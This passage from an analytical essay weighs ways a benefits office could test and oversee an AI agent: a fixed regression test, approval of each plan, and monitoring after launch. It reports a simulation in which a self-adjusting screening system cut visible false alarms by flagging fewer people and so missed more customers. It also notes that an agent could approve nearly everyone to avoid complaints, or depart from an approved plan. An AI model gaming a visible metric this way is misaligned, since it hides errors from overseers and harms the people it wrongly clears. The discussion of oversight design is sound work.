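A simulation in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) shows why the test must include errors that nobody normally sees. The simulated system screens bank customers and adjusts its own rules. Analysts review every customer it flags but only 5% of those it clears, so they see nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. When the system could adopt any change that reduced visible errors, it adopted 309 harmful ones. It cut false alarms by flagging fewer people, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers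 it should have flagged.

Akhtyamov then added a fixed test on past cases. A change had to produce a statistically significant improvement and could introduce errors in at most 0.5% of previously correct answers. The system adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of them increased errors on past cases that the test had not used. The benefits office has a similar problem if it judges updates by complaints from refused families, because an agent that approved nearly everyone would get very few complaints.

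The simulation is only modest evidence about real agents, because it used no language model or real data and the correct repair was always among the available options. It did reveal two practical problems. First, after the law changed, the test rejected every proposed change until Akhtyamov relabelled the old cases under the new rule. If parliament raised the income limit for the supplement, the office would likewise have to decide its 600 test cases again. Second, when the law changed most drastically, the fixed test blocked the correct repair in half the runs.

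A plan approved in advance also covers only the changes its author foresaw. A model update is easy to foresee and a payment tool is fairly easy, but few offices would have thought of the employment agency's agent.

### Approving each plan

Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could approve an agent's plans one at a time instead of approving the agent itself. If an official told the agent to clear a backlog, it would first submit a plan, for example to write to 300 families and propose refusals for those who don't reply within thirty days. The official could then strike out the refusals. This approach avoids having to list every use beforehand, which is impossible, and it would still work after all three changes.

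It is also the most expensive option to run. Spending five minutes on a plan for each of the 10,000 eligible applications would take officials 833 hours a year, or about half of one person's working time. Officials who approve plans all day may also stop reading them. The office could save money by requiring plans only for unusual instructions and for actions that staff cannot undo. But an agent may depart from its plan when a step fails, so software would have to block any action outside the approved plan. Reid and colleagues offer the idea as one possible answer to an open question and report no trials of it.

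### Learning from use

They also suggest treating an agent like an apprentice, who earns trust through a record of good work. The office would monitor the agent after launch and treat the results as part of the assessment. Each month, it would recheck 50 random decisions, both approvals and refusals, and plant ten errors in the officials' files. It would count overruled drafts and blocked searches, and write down in advance which results would lead it to suspend the agent. For instance, if officials caught fewer than seven of the ten planted errors, the agent would stop drafting refusals until the office knew why.

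Only this approach provides evidence about real applicants, real workloads and officials who have worked with the agent for a year. It is also the only one likely to detect the employment agency's agent without anyone reporting it, since overruled drafts might suddenly increase. It requires ongoing time from someone experienced enough to decide 50 cases a month from scratch.

Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does, as they could an apprentice. The office can partly address this by keeping a named official responsible for every decision, but that official may sign 40 drafts a day that somebody else would once have had to defend. An apprentice also remains the same person from one year to the next, whereas a model update in effect replaces the agent with a new one. If the supplier updates the model every four months and the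 office rechecks 50 decisions a month, the office checks only 200 decisions per version. Even if it finds no errors in them, the true error rate could be 1.5%.

An agent that saved the officials' corrections as notes would also change between updates. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider must document whether a system keeps learning after deployment and how human oversight affects what it learns.

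The main objection to learning from use is that it exposes people to the agent before the evidence exists. A family wrongly refused benefits in the first month has in effect served as a test case that improves the agent for later applicants. The family can't go to another benefits office instead.

The office can gather much of this evidence without putting anyone at risk, by having the agent draft decisions that nobody uses or by rerunning selected old cases. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues estimated how often an agent would do harm if software refused its riskiest commands and let it try something else. From the old logs alone, the rate could be anywhere between 10% and 45%. Rerunning only the affected cases from saved copies of the system gave 15.8%, and a later live trial gave 16.5%. Once the logs existed, testing this rule and a second one by rerunning cases took about half as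 many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to settle both. The experiment used fairly small models on a test computer, and an office can rerun cases this way only if it has saved the necessary copies beforehand.

Another argument for learning from use is that waiting also exposes people to harm. Officials made mistakes before the agent arrived, perhaps more than they make with it, and slow decisions leave families without money. This is a good argument for using an agent that has passed the office's own tests, but a poor one for using an untested agent, because the office would have no reason to expect fewer mistakes.

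Neither reply helps a family that cannot wait for the office to correct an error. The office can apologise for asking for missing papers twice, so it can reasonably learn from use how well the agent writes letters. But a family wrongly refused the supplement may lose its home before the next monthly check. During the trial period, the office could provisionally pay every family whose refusal the agent drafted, until a second official decides the case without seeing the draft. The office would then bear the cost of gathering the evidence.
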